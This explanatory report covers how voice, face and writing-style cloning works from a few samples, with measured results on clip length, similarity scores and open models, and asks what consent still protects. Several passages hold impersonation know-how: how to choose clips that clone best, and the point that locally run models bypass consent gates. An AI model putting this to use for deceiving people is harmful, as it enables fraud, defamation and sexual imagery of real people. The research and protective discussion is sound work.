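# Copying a person's voice, face or writing style from a few samples, and whether consent still protects anyone

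## What it means to copy a person from a few samples, and what consent was meant to do

Identity capture means obtaining enough of a person's voice, face or writing style for a generative model to produce new material that passes as theirs. A generative model is a program that learns patterns from many recordings, pictures or texts and then makes more of the same kind. To imitate one person, it needs a reference sample, which is a recording, photograph or text for it to follow. A cloned voice can read out sentences its owner never spoke. A model can use a portrait to make a picture of a scene that never took place. A language model shown a few blog posts can write another in a similar style, although researchers still disagree about how well this works for an ordinary writer.

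Until recently, machines could do little to copy a person's voice, face or writing style without that person's help. Much of the protection consent offered came from being able to refuse that help. The history of synthetic speech shows most clearly how the person's help became unnecessary.

### From the recording studio to the borrowed clip

Early speech synthesisers joined up fragments of recorded speech, and each new voice needed its own database of recordings, which *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes as laborious to build. CHATR, a system from a research laboratory in Kyoto, needed about an hour of speech from the person, according to *Vocal Identity Under Siege by AI Voice Cloning Technologies* (Lee and Sun, 2026), a comparative legal study. Neural networks sounded far better but at first needed even more speech. *Neural Voice Cloning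 with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that a model of a single speaker needed about 20 hours, while a model that learned 108 speakers together needed about 20 minutes from each. People who read the news or audiobooks for a living had already recorded that much, so refusing to record more protected them less than it seemed to. Nearly everyone else could prevent a copy by not being recorded.

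Fine-tuning reduced the amount of recorded speech needed to copy a voice. A developer takes a model that has already learned to speak from many people and trains it further on one person's recordings, which changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Arık and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu compared this with a second method, in which a separate network computes a compact description of the new voice and the speech model takes that description as an input. Fine-tuning the whole model took between half a minute and five minutes per person and required storing about 25 million weights for each, while the second method took 1.5 to 3.5 seconds and required storing 512 numbers. The fine-tuned copies sounded slightly more natural and slightly closer to the original, but the second method needed so much less time and storage that the field was fairly clearly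 heading toward it.

Also in 2018, *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues) described a Google system for zero-shot cloning, now the standard case, in which a model imitates a person it never trained on from a reference sample supplied at the time of use. The system needed only a few seconds of speech and no change to the model's parameters. Part of the aim was to help people who have lost their voice and cannot record new training material. Researchers still use cloning to help people with impaired speech. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) clones the voices of people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech slurred or slow, from one recording each, so that speech recognisers can be trained to recognise their speech without more recording sessions.

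Jia and colleagues also named the obvious misuse, impersonating someone "without their consent", but were reassured that their system's voices were easy to tell from real ones. On a five-point scale of similarity, raters gave 4.67 to two real recordings of the same person and only 3.28 to a clone paired with its original. By March 2025, however, Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) described copies as "virtually indistinguishable from the original to the human ear". That is a journalist's summary, not a measurement, but it would not have fit the 2018 system.

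Cloning still depends on many hours of speech, but other people now supply them. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), which puts the usual reference clip at three to ten seconds, used a model trained on 581,000 hours of multilingual speech. Refusing consent to training therefore makes a person no safer from zero-shot cloning, even if it keeps every recording of her out of every training set. The model has already learned from strangers' recordings how voices differ, and the clip only has to show which voice to produce.

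### What the model takes from the sample

Many of these systems start with an encoder, a recognition network that turns the clip into a list of numbers called an identity embedding. The embeddings of two samples from one person are closer together than those of samples from two people. Jia and colleagues trained their encoder on recordings of 18,000 people to judge whether two utterances came from the same speaker, and its embeddings were 256 numbers long. The clip can be any length. In *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), the encoder reduces any recording to a list of one fixed size and needs no transcript. A speech generator then takes the embedding and a text and produces the audio.

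Other systems work by continuation, in which the user puts the reference recording and its transcript before the new text and the model carries on in the same voice. *Beyond Fixed Targets* (2026) describes this procedure, but is mainly about adapting a model to a speaker from a single recording. Even adaptation to one person is therefore no longer a sign that the person cooperated.

In both designs the user supplies the words, and increasingly the delivery does not depend on the clip either. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses the clip to establish who is speaking and the new text to determine how the sentence should sound. A dull recording of someone reading out term dates could therefore be used to produce a message in a very different tone.

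Researchers commonly judge a copy by a similarity score, which measures how close its identity embedding is to that of the real person. Each embedding is a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in space, and the usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. To calculate it, one multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the two arrows' lengths multiplied together. If three numbers were enough, a real voice might give (2, 1, 2), its clone (1, 2, 2) and some other person (2, −2, 1). Each arrow has length 3, so the clone scores (2 + 2 + 4)/9, or about 0.89, and the other person scores (4 − 2 + 2)/9, or about 0.44. Two arrows pointing in the same direction would score 1.

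The score depends on the network that computes the embeddings, so 0.89 from one network may not mean the same as 0.89 from another. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) therefore reports results from three networks. Sun and colleagues add that automatic measures often miss rhythm, emotion and emphasis, which a relative might notice, though perhaps not in a panic on a bad phone line. Faces have the same kind of embeddings and similarity scores. For writing, the nearest equivalent is authorship verification, which estimates whether the same person wrote two texts.

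### The people involved

At least six parties can be involved in a copy or harmed by it. One is the person copied, and another is whoever holds the sample, who may be an employer, a school or a relative with a public account. A developer builds the model, a user makes the copy with it, and a platform distributes the copy. The sixth is the recipient, whom the copy deceives.

Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in *Not My Voice!*, developed a similar classification from 35 reported incidents involving synthetic speech between 2019 and 2023. They separate those who create a system from those who deploy one, and they divide the people affected into those whose voices are copied, those who interact with the system, those who suffer from it, and those it excludes. Discussions of consent tend to leave out the third group. In a swatting attack, a caller uses a synthetic voice to report a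 bomb threat or other emergency so that armed police will go to an innocent person's address. The police are deceived by the call and also do the damage. The householder's voice was not copied and they did not hear the call, so their consent was never at issue.

In a Maryland case that Lee and Sun recount, the person copied had no chance to refuse at any stage. After a high school principal declined to renew an athletic director's contract, the athletic director created a synthetic recording of the principal making racist remarks. The recording went online, and the public turned on the principal. He denied that it was him, but it took FBI forensic analysts to support his denial. They found traces of AI generation, along with background noise that a human editor had added for realism. The athletic director later took a plea deal and received four months in prison.

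### Two permissions

Consent to collection is permission to take, store or process a sample of a person, while consent to the copy is permission to make or publish new material that imitates the person. Data protection law sets conditions on what counts as consent, but the problem starts with this simpler distinction. A parent who signs a school's photography form has consented to collection and has very probably never heard of consent to the copy.

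Copying a person's voice and getting their consent used to go together. Someone who spent days in a studio recording for a synthetic voice knew, at least roughly, what the recordings were for, and could ask for money, set limits or leave. A column for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives three reasons this control matters: autonomy, because people use their voice to speak for themselves and prove who they are; dignity; and accuracy, because a false recording misrepresents the person it imitates. A veto protects all three if it works.

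Some developers have tried to restore the second permission. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, a proposal from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes a "voice consent gate" that checks for consent when someone makes the clone. Checking then makes sense because the sample may already have been public for years. But the gate restricts only people who use a tool that has one.

Consent protects people by letting them refuse. How much protection does it still offer when refusing no longer keeps the copier from getting what they need?

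Refusing consent did not always prevent copying in the past. After Bette Midler turned down a Ford advertisement, the company hired another singer who sounded very like her. Midler sued, and a US appeals court ruled on the case in 1988. Lee and Sun think such imitation was fairly rare, because few people can do a convincing impression of a particular voice. The case also suggests that refusal has a second function, which is to put the copier in the wrong, even when the copier needs nothing from the person being copied. That may be of little use to someone who has no lawyer and cannot identify the copier.

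### Four cases

Four imaginary people make the question less abstract. They have different samples in circulation and different things to fear.

The first is a teacher. With her agreement, her school's web page has a 12-second clip of her welcoming new families. Her risks are fraud and defamation. *Россиян предупредили о схеме обмана от имени учителей* (2026), a Russian news item from Infox.ru, reports that in October 2026 Russia's Interior Ministry warned of AI-generated voice messages in which a child's teacher seems to report an urgent problem and asks the parents to send money at once. Parents who are deceived lose the money, and the teacher loses at least some of their trust. The defamation risk is the same as in the Maryland case, except that the victim is less senior.

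The second is a pupil with one public photograph, also on a school's website, which someone could use to make sexual imagery of him. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material online, reported that somebody had already taken other pupils' pictures from a secondary school's site, used AI to turn them into such material and sent the results to the school with a ransom demand. Lucas (2026) reported in *More schools fear blackmail over pupil images posted online*, an article for the trade paper Schools Week, that Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises more than 1,300 schools, was then "absolutely inundated" with questions.

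*Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* (Lucas, 2026) reports a later survey by Aidos, a safeguarding platform, in which 49 per cent of 500 UK headteachers had dealt with a pupil's image being misused, manipulated or used in a blackmail attempt. That figure is not limited to AI fakes. Fewer than half of the heads said their image consent process covered deepfakes at all. A working group on online harms has recommended that schools take down every identifiable picture of a pupil, which would mean withholding the sample instead of relying on consent forms. Schools also face legal risk, and Tes Magazine's *How schools can avoid liability over the misuse of their photos* (2026) offers a lawyer's advice on protecting themselves.

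A working voice actor cannot withhold samples, because he needs them to get hired. A copy harms him by taking his work, even when nobody is deceived. A client may know that the voice is synthetic and choose it for its lower price. Hutiri and colleagues found five incidents of this type and call them identity hijack, because the companies wanted certain qualities, such as "a female voice with a North American accent", and did not care whose they were. Many of the actors had signed contracts that allowed unlimited use of their recordings, some as early as 2005, long before anyone could have told them what that would include. They had consented to the collection of their recordings and perhaps, on paper, to the copy too. Lee and Sun report that Greg Marston, a British actor with more than twenty years' experience, came across a clone of his own voice in an online demonstration.

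The last case is an essayist with hundreds of posts on a public blog. The harm she faces is impersonation in text, such as a fake email to an editor or an invented article under her name that her regular readers accept as hers. Hers is the least certain of the four cases. A forger could always try this by hand, and a fake email may succeed without closely matching her style, because the reader has only the words, the name and the address to go on. A model might let a forger produce more fakes, in a style close enough to hers to fool people who know her writing.

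## How much speech a voice clone needs

The teacher's clip lasts 12 seconds. Current systems can produce speech that resembles hers from about three seconds of audio, and a longer clip improves the copy, quickly at first and then very little. Published estimates of where the improvement stops range from 4 to 30 seconds, partly because researchers measure different things on different systems. Studies more consistently find that a few seconds are enough to copy most of the sound of a person's voice, but much less of how they talk.

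### How a clip becomes new speech

Digital audio is a long list of numbers, often 24,000 per second, which is awkward for a model to predict directly. Many systems therefore start with a neural audio codec, a program that compresses sound by cutting it into short frames and describing each frame with a few whole numbers, called codes or tokens. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole procedure for a Microsoft system of the same name. The system's frames last about 13 milliseconds and have eight codes each, so a three-second clip becomes roughly 1,800 codes.

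To continue a recording in the same voice, the system joins the clip's transcript to the new sentence and puts the clip's codes at the start of the sequence to be completed. A language model then computes the probability of each possible next code, given the text and all the codes so far, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the sentence ends. This model produces only the first code of each frame, which gives a coarse version of the sound. A second model fills in the other seven, and a decoder turns the codes back into audio.

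No instruction tells the model to keep the voice. The voice carries over because of the training, in which the developers used some 50,000 hours of audiobooks by about 7,000 readers and adjusted the model's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, text)

Here cₜ stands for the codes in frame t. The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to the codes that actually came next. In a recording of one reader, the speech that follows is nearly always in the same voice, so after three seconds of a stranger's speech, the most probable continuation has the same voice, room acoustics and mood. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), which introduced the original VALL-E, reports that the output keeps the clip's acoustic environment and the speaker's emotion.

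Other systems fill a gap instead of continuing a sequence. They use a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each pitch from moment to moment, or similar features. To train ZipVoice, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, Zhu, Kang and colleagues (*ZipVoice*, 2025) hid 70 to 100 per cent of each recording and had the model restore the hidden part from the text and whatever remained. To clone a voice, the user supplies the clip as the visible part, and the system adds a blank stretch after it. The blank's length is proportional to the number of speech sounds in the new sentence, so a sentence with twice as many as the clip gets twice the time.

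The blank starts as random noise, and the model turns it into speech in small steps, a method called flow matching. Training mixes noise x₀ with real speech x₁ in varying proportions, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and the model learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀. If one point in the spectrogram is 0.2 in the noise and 1.0 in the speech, the difference is 0.8, and a perfect model taking 16 equal steps would add 0.05 each time.

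Systems that work only from an embedding don't use the clip itself when they generate new speech. In *MambaVoiceCloning*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute the embedding by averaging lists of numbers from each moment of the clip. A longer clip only makes the average steadier, which may be one reason such a system soon stops improving as clips get longer.

### VALL-E and "human parity"

VALL-E needed a three-second recording and no fine-tuning, and people have quoted the three-second figure ever since. But its output varied between attempts, and more cautious sampling could trap it in an endless loop. VALL-E 2 checks whether the audio code it has just picked appears more than once in the previous ten. If so, it picks again from all possible codes, which breaks the loop.

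Chen and colleagues announced that VALL-E 2 had reached "human parity", meaning that its speech scored better than real speech on two sets of recordings. A speech recogniser got fewer words wrong, and listeners rated the speech as more natural and more similar to the speaker. One set was LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, and the other was VCTK, in which 108 English speakers with a range of accents read sentences aloud. The developers stated that their conclusion rested on those two sets alone.

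The listening test of VALL-E 2 on LibriSpeech used 20 American raters and 40 cases, one for each reader. The raters gave the clones 4.61 out of 5 for similarity to the reference clip, and gave real recordings of the same readers 4.13. In Google's 2018 test, the real recordings had scored much higher than the clones. On naturalness, scored from −3 to 3, VALL-E 2's clones were ahead of the real recordings by a negligible 0.033.

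Raters could score a clone as more similar to the reader than a real recording because they compared both with a single clip. A clone made from that clip also copies its microphone, its room and the reader's mood that day, while a real recording of another passage may differ in all of these. Zhu and colleagues' raters also scored one system's clones above real recordings, at 4.10 against 3.36. In the VALL-E 2 test, a recognition network ranked them the other way round, with similarity scores of 0.779 for real recordings and 0.643 for clones. "Human parity" therefore meant that paid listeners found a clone at least as similar to a clip as another recording of the same reader. It did not measure whether the reader's family would have accepted the clone.

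### What each extra second adds

Turetzky and Adi (2026) ran the best-controlled comparison of clip lengths in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS*. They chose a random 30 seconds from each of 400 English YouTube recordings and cut it into clips of 3, 5 and 10 seconds. Three open-weight models then generated speech from each clip for five new sentences, three times per sentence. The similarity score compares the generated speech with other passages by the same speaker, not with the clip, although those passages were recorded with the same microphone in the same room.

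| Model | Random 3 s clip | Random 5 s clip | Random 10 s clip | Best 3 s clip, found by trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.650 | 0.633 |
| Chatterbox | 0.522 | 0.573 | 0.622 | 0.620 |
| F5-TTS | 0.538 | 0.603 | 0.663 | 0.637 |

Going from 3 seconds to 10 adds between 0.09 and 0.13 to the score, and about half of that gain comes from the first two extra seconds. The last column is the score for a random 3-second clip plus the gain from choosing the clip well. Someone who tries all the short clips and keeps the one that clones best does nearly as well as someone with a random clip three times as long. This requires having several clips, but anyone copying a person who posts short videos has them, so keeping each public recording short would not protect that person much.

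The length of the reference clip seems to matter less to human listeners. Kumar and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how similar clones were to the speaker, using references of different lengths from VCTK. The average rating was 3.87 out of 5 for 2 seconds, 3.94 for 4, 4.02 for 6 and 4.03 for 8, each with a margin of error of about 0.1. Ratings rose with length, as one would expect, but going from 2 to 8 seconds added only 0.16 of a point, and the intervals for those two lengths overlap slightly.

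*Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* reports an earlier plateau. Over 82 runs, similarity rose with the length of the reference up to 4 seconds and then hardly changed. One of the recognition networks showed a sharp fall below 2 seconds. The paper describes this curve but doesn't give the scores. The plateau starts at the longest reference length used in training, which ranged from 1.2 to 4 seconds, so it may reflect that training more than anything about voices.

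*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later peak in PatientDesk AI's tests of its own Turkish speech model, which used reference recordings of 5 to 120 seconds. Similarity rose from 0.56 at 5 seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds. With longer recordings the model broke down, and by 60 seconds the speech recogniser's character error rate was 47 per cent. The test used only four speakers, and the developers advise against reading much into differences below about 0.05. The rise is larger than that, but the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

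The effect of clip length can be bigger when the recordings are rough. *Zero-Shot TTS with Enhanced Audio Prompts* (Giraldo, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues, 2026) compared the longest and shortest clips available for each speaker in a set of spontaneous, noisy speech. With F5-TTS, the similarity score was 0.35 for the longer clips, which averaged 7.7 seconds, and 0.24 for the shorter ones, which averaged 5.5. The extra two seconds probably don't explain the whole difference, since the clips also differed in what the speakers were saying and how.

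These curves can't be compared directly with one another. Different recognition networks give the same clones different scores. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, which used three networks, the clones from one version of Qwen3-TTS scored 0.678, 0.936 and 0.840. Scores also vary with the speakers chosen. In *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) got 0.56 for Chinese speakers and 0.77 for English speakers from a single model with ten-second clips. Some researchers compare the clone with the clip it was made from, while others use different recordings of the speaker, which is usually a harder test.

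Two real recordings of one person score below 1, and how far below also varies between experiments. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, such pairs averaged 0.690 on LibriSpeech, where ZipVoice reached 0.668, so a clone that scores well below 1 may be almost as close to the speaker as another real recording. Across experiments, though, scores generally rise steeply over the first few seconds of sample speech and change much less after that.

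### The sound of a voice and the way a person speaks

Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two people's voices when they say the same word at the same pitch and volume. It stays fairly stable from one sentence to the next, so a short clip can show most of it. Prosody, which includes pace, pauses, emphasis and intonation, changes with the situation. Three seconds of a welcome message give one example of how the teacher greets people, but don't show how she sounds when she is annoyed.

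Chen, Xu and colleagues tested a model with much longer recordings, giving it between 30 seconds and 30 minutes of speech from each of 37 Chinese and English speakers, without fine-tuning it on those speakers. They compared where the clone paused, stressed words and raised its pitch with the speaker's own reading of each of 2,728 test sentences. As the recordings got longer, similarity of timbre stayed about level, while speaking rate, emphasis and intonation improved overall. Most measures peaked at around 10 minutes.

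The system's design partly explains why the line is level. A separate encoder supplies the timbre, while the long recording passes through a component built to capture prosody. The result therefore doesn't show that longer recordings never improve timbre, and the Turkish experiments suggest that they can when a model is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning for about two minutes on one to five minutes of speech raised the average similarity score across four speakers from 0.65 to 0.77. More audio did not always help, though. For one speaker, 580 seconds gave a lower score than 78 seconds, perhaps because the shorter set came from a recording session closer to the test.

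Improving prosody also required a model that could use the extra speech. Listeners rated how closely each clone's delivery matched the real reading, on a scale of 1 to 5. The underlying model, given a ten-second clip, scored 2.94 in Chinese and 3.13 in English. The finished system, given ten minutes, scored 3.53 in both. An intermediate version that was also given ten minutes, but had not gone through the last stage of training, scored only about 3.2. The correlation between the finished system's intonation and the speaker's was still just 0.47 in Chinese and 0.34 in English, although 1 is not a realistic target because nobody reads a sentence in exactly the same way twice.

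Someone with the teacher's clip can copy her voice but will mostly have to invent her manner of speaking, or leave that to the model. Parents who have met her twice may not know her manner well enough to notice. The voice actor is in a worse position, because his published demo reels and audiobooks contain hours of the delivery that clients pay him for, which is the part that takes longest to copy.

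### Do people take the copy for the person?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that participants judged a clone to have the same identity as its real counterpart about 80 per cent of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

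The 80 per cent figure matters more for impersonation, because a clone has to pass as a particular person. The 60 per cent figure may overstate how well people detect synthetic voices outside an experiment. Participants know that some of the voices could be artificial and have nothing else to focus on, whereas someone who answers a call about an apparent emergency probably isn't wondering whether the voice is synthetic.

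Clones have not overtaken real voices in every respect. Earlier research found that people judge some AI-generated faces to be more human than photographs of real people, an effect called hyperrealism. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in voices, testing both clones and artificial voices with no specific human counterpart. It found that the clones sounded realistic, but not more so than real people. An impersonator, however, only needs a voice that sounds real enough to be believed.

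Practice does not obviously help people recognise AI voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to subtle acoustic differences between human and AI voices, but did not make listeners better at telling the voices apart. The researchers hope that more specialised training could turn the brain response into better decisions. The experiment tested whether listeners could tell that a voice was artificial, and someone who can't might still notice that a supposed friend sounds wrong.

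Knowing the speaker could make a clone easier or harder to detect. A husband or close colleague knows how a woman pauses and which words she stresses, and clones made from short clips copy those habits worst. But he also expects to hear her when her name appears on the screen, and that expectation can hide many small faults. Crowd workers' ratings of strangers' voices can't show which effect is stronger.

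### Where cloning goes wrong

Noise is the most common obstacle. When the background was only 12 decibels quieter than the speech, the Turkish model skipped 29 to 49 per cent of the words. Cleaning the clip first only partly helps. Giraldo and colleagues found that it raised an automatic quality rating for F5-TTS from 3.51 to 3.89 but reduced the clone's similarity to the real recording from 0.35 to 0.28. The cleaning software may remove some of the voice along with the noise, or the original similarity score may have partly reflected noise present in both.

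Choosing a clip by ear does not solve the problem either. Turetzky and Adi found that different models largely agree on which clips give the most similar voice, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.88, so similarity seems to depend on the clip itself. The models agree much less on which clips lead to clear speech. Those that take a transcript did somewhat better with clips that end in silence, but this made no difference for Chatterbox, which takes only audio. Picking the clip with the best predicted sound quality mainly made the output sound more natural and achieved only part of the possible gain in clarity.

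Saygili and colleagues first offered cloning by the continuation method, and customers complained of missing words, silent gaps and loops. When the developers stopped supplying a transcript, used the clip only to set the voice and added automatic checks on each stretch of output, skipped words fell from 21.9 per cent to 1.7 per cent. The similarity score stayed the same on clean clips.

A cloned voice usually sounds less like the original speaker in another language, though how much less depends on the model. In the 82-run sweep, the average drop was about 0.05. The Turkish model scored only 0.41 when generating Turkish speech from an English recording, but a model nearly five times its size, further trained by the same company on its Turkish data, scored 0.64. Kumar and colleagues trained only on English and still got good ratings for naturalness in Spanish, German and French, with errors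 such as misplaced stress in long German compounds. A native speaker would notice those errors, but they affect the pronunciation more than the identity of the voice.

Most of these failures matter little to a patient copier, who can try again. Chen, Liu and colleagues generated each sentence five times with VALL-E 2 and used automatic scores to pick the best version. Average similarity rose from 0.643 to 0.687, and the recogniser's word errors fell from 1.5 per cent to 0.7. Someone preparing a voice message or a fake recording can do the same and also listen to the result. Reliability matters much more in a live phone call, where the copier can't redo a sentence before the listener hears it.

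### What anyone can download

Open-weight models were slightly behind the best closed ones in 2025. In *Selective Classifier-Free Guidance for Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Zheng and Maleki (2025) measured similarity scores of 0.679 for F5-TTS and 0.660 for CosyVoice 2 on a standard English test. Reported scores for the three closed systems in their comparison ranged from 0.720 to 0.762. Zhu and colleagues measured a score of 0.734 for real recordings of the same speakers on that test. Two of the closed systems had therefore scored higher than real speech, so the score was of little further use for judging them.

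Downloadable models have since become easier to run and more dependable. ZipVoice, whose code and weights are public, has 123 million parameters, which would take up about half a gigabyte at four bytes each. It scored 0.697 for similarity on the same English test. When the smaller version of Qwen3-TTS cloned 30 English speakers from studio recordings, a speech recogniser got 0.8 per cent of the cloned words wrong.

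Ordinary recordings are a better guide to what a stranger could do, and Turetzky and Adi's results are the most useful here. They counted an output as a failure if the speech recogniser got at least half the words wrong or the model ran on far too long. With a random three-second clip from a YouTube video, about 3 per cent of outputs from Qwen3-TTS and F5-TTS failed, as did 0.4 per cent of Chatterbox's. With ten seconds, all three models failed less than 2 per cent of the time. A consent gate does not apply to someone who runs one of these models on their own computer.

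## What one photograph gives away about a face

The pupil's one public photograph shows his face from one angle, with one expression, and perhaps nothing below the collar. Image models can use a picture like this to make new ones of him in other poses, clothes and places, and a face-recognition program will usually match them to him. The model makes up whatever the photograph doesn't show, and viewers often don't notice.

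### From fine-tuning to a photograph in the prompt

*DreamBooth* (2022) showed how to fine-tune an image generator on three to five pictures of a subject and tie them to a unique label. Anyone who then puts the label in a prompt gets that subject in a new scene. The demonstrations used animals and objects, but the method also works on people. Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *HiFi-Portrait*, put the training time at half an hour or more per person. Many users now train only a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA, and leave the generator unchanged. They still need several pictures. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), which is about protecting photographs from this kind of copying, used four per person in its fine-tuning tests. Anyone with the resulting file can make more pictures of the person without having a photograph.

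*InstantID* (2024) needed only one photograph and no training on the person. It attaches an adapter, a set of extra layers, to a ready-made generator. Like ZipVoice, the generator starts from random noise and works in small steps, adjusting every patch of the picture at each step to fit the prompt. In the usual design, the adapter computes a second adjustment from the face's identity embedding and adds it to the first. The prompt then mostly determines the scene, and the embedding determines whose face appears in it. *PuLID* (2024) works the same way, training the added layers on 1.5 million images of people and leaving the rest of the generator unchanged. As with voices, the system learns mostly from other people's data, and copying a new face takes seconds.

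General image editors don't need a separate adapter. The user's photograph and written description of what should happen to the person in it together form the model's prompt. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), a paper on previews of cosmetic surgery, lists several such editors available in November 2026, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1. Ren, Zhang and Xia point out in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) that such a model has to work out the person's appearance again for every request.

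| Method | Photographs needed | Preparation for each person | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3 to 5 | Half an hour or more | Changed weights or a LoRA file that can reproduce the person |
| Adapter | 1 | None; a picture takes seconds | Nothing in the model, but the user can save the embedding |
| General editor | 1 | None | Nothing in the model, but the service may keep the upload |

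Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells a service that trains a profile of the person once, stores it outside any image model and reuses it with whichever model the customer prefers. They acknowledge that such a profile calls for the person's consent and a way to delete it. A LoRA raises the same issues of consent and deletion, and deleting the original file does little to protect the person once others have shared copies.

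### What counts as a good likeness

Most of this research measures likeness with ArcFace, a face-recognition network that represents a face's identity as an embedding of 512 numbers (*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2026). The similarity score is again the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

Real photographs of the same person score well below 1, because pose, light and expression all change the embedding. In *IConFace* (2026), the average was 0.612, and 88 per cent of samples fell below 0.7. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.677 for a different set of people. Photographs of different people score far lower. According to *AIFR* (2026), only one such pair in 1,000 scores above about 0.2, and one in 10,000 above 0.25 to 0.30.

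A copy that scores 0.45 would therefore pass as the person at either threshold, although it resembles him less than another real photograph usually would. This matters for automatic face checks, such as a bank's, but a friend might not accept the likeness. A score above 0.7 should arouse suspicion, because ordinary photographs of one person seldom match so closely.

### When the model hands the photograph back

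Many models learn by rebuilding a photograph from a face cut out of that same photograph. Copying the face is the easiest way to reduce the training error, and the models still tend to copy after training. When a user asks for a smile, such a model may return the neutral expression in the input photograph. Copying also raises the similarity score, because researchers have mostly compared the output with the input.

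Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *WithAnyone*, built a benchmark to separate likeness from copying. Each of its 435 cases has a real target photograph of one to four people, a written description of it, and a different photograph of each person. The model gets the description and the other photographs, but not the target. The researchers then measure how close each generated face is to the input and to the target. They combine the two in a copy-paste score:

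(angle to the target − angle to the input) / angle between the two real photographs

The score is 1 if the model returns the input face, −1 if it matches the target exactly, and 0 if the output is equally far from both. InstantID's output had an average similarity of 0.464 to the target, which is an angle of about 62.4 degrees, and 0.734 to the input, or 42.8 degrees. The two real photographs had a similarity of 0.521 to each other, or 58.6 degrees. These averages give a score of (62.4 − 42.8)/58.6, or about 0.33, close to the 0.337 that the researchers got by scoring each case and averaging the results.

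The table shows results for pictures of one person. The row for AnyPhoto, a later model, comes from *AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026), which used the same benchmark.

| Model | Similarity to the input | Similarity to the target | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID | 0.734 | 0.464 | 0.337 |
| PuLID | 0.705 | 0.452 | 0.315 |
| AnyPhoto | 0.600 | 0.448 | 0.176 |
| GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.425 | 0.178 |
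| WithAnyone | 0.578 | 0.460 | 0.144 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.408 | 0.324 | 0.099 |
| The input photograph, unchanged | 1.000 | 0.521 | 0.999 |

InstantID easily beats WithAnyone by the usual measure, but the two are level when compared against the photograph that neither model had seen. Much of InstantID's apparent advantage came from copying. The benchmark needs both measurements because, as the last row shows, returning the input untouched would give a higher similarity to the target than any model achieved. The row also shows that in 2025 and early 2026 none of these models produced a likeness as good as another real photograph.

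WithAnyone copies less because its developers collected many photographs of each person and, for part of the training, used one as the input and a different one as the target. In tests with two people per picture, leaving out this stage raised the copy-paste score from 0.161 to 0.239 but barely changed similarity to the target. The most extreme copying was in Yuan's early versions of AnyPhoto, which scored 0.82 to 0.84 for similarity to the input. When the prompt asked for a line drawing, the face looked like a photograph stuck onto it. The finished model scored 0.587 and drew the face in the requested style.

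Copying the expression from the photograph is a problem for a user who wants a different one, but it doesn't protect the pupil. A convincing picture of him in a scene he was never in may need only the expression he already has.

Even a comparison with unseen photographs can mislead. MYSTIQUE, a face-swapping system from researchers at Netflix and two universities, is intended for film work such as putting an actor's face on a stunt double. Cheng and colleagues compared it with an older program, InSwapper, which scored 0.715 against photographs it had not received, higher than a real photograph of the person being copied. Yet when raters were asked which result looked more like that person, they chose MYSTIQUE's in 98 per cent of trials. InSwapper had kept most of the jawline of the person whose face it replaced, and ArcFace responds little to the shape of a face. Human judgement is also an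 imperfect standard, since the raters agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### One photograph against twenty-four

Cheng and colleagues also provide the clearest measurement of what extra photographs add, because they scored the results against 24 photographs they had held back. MYSTIQUE averaged 0.467 with one photograph of the person and 0.601 with 24, compared with 0.677 for a real photograph. The additional 23 photographs therefore closed nearly two thirds of the gap, but the copy made from one photograph was already well past the thresholds in *AIFR*. Other programs gained less, between 0.059 and 0.109, from averaging the embeddings of 24 photographs.

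Xu, Zhai and colleagues found a smaller gain and an earlier plateau. Their system's similarity score was 0.619 with one reference, 0.638 with two and 0.652 with four, and further pictures did not help. They had trained it with one to four references, so the plateau may be due more to the training than to faces, as with one of the voice systems. They also scored the output against the reference photographs, so copying those photographs would raise the score.

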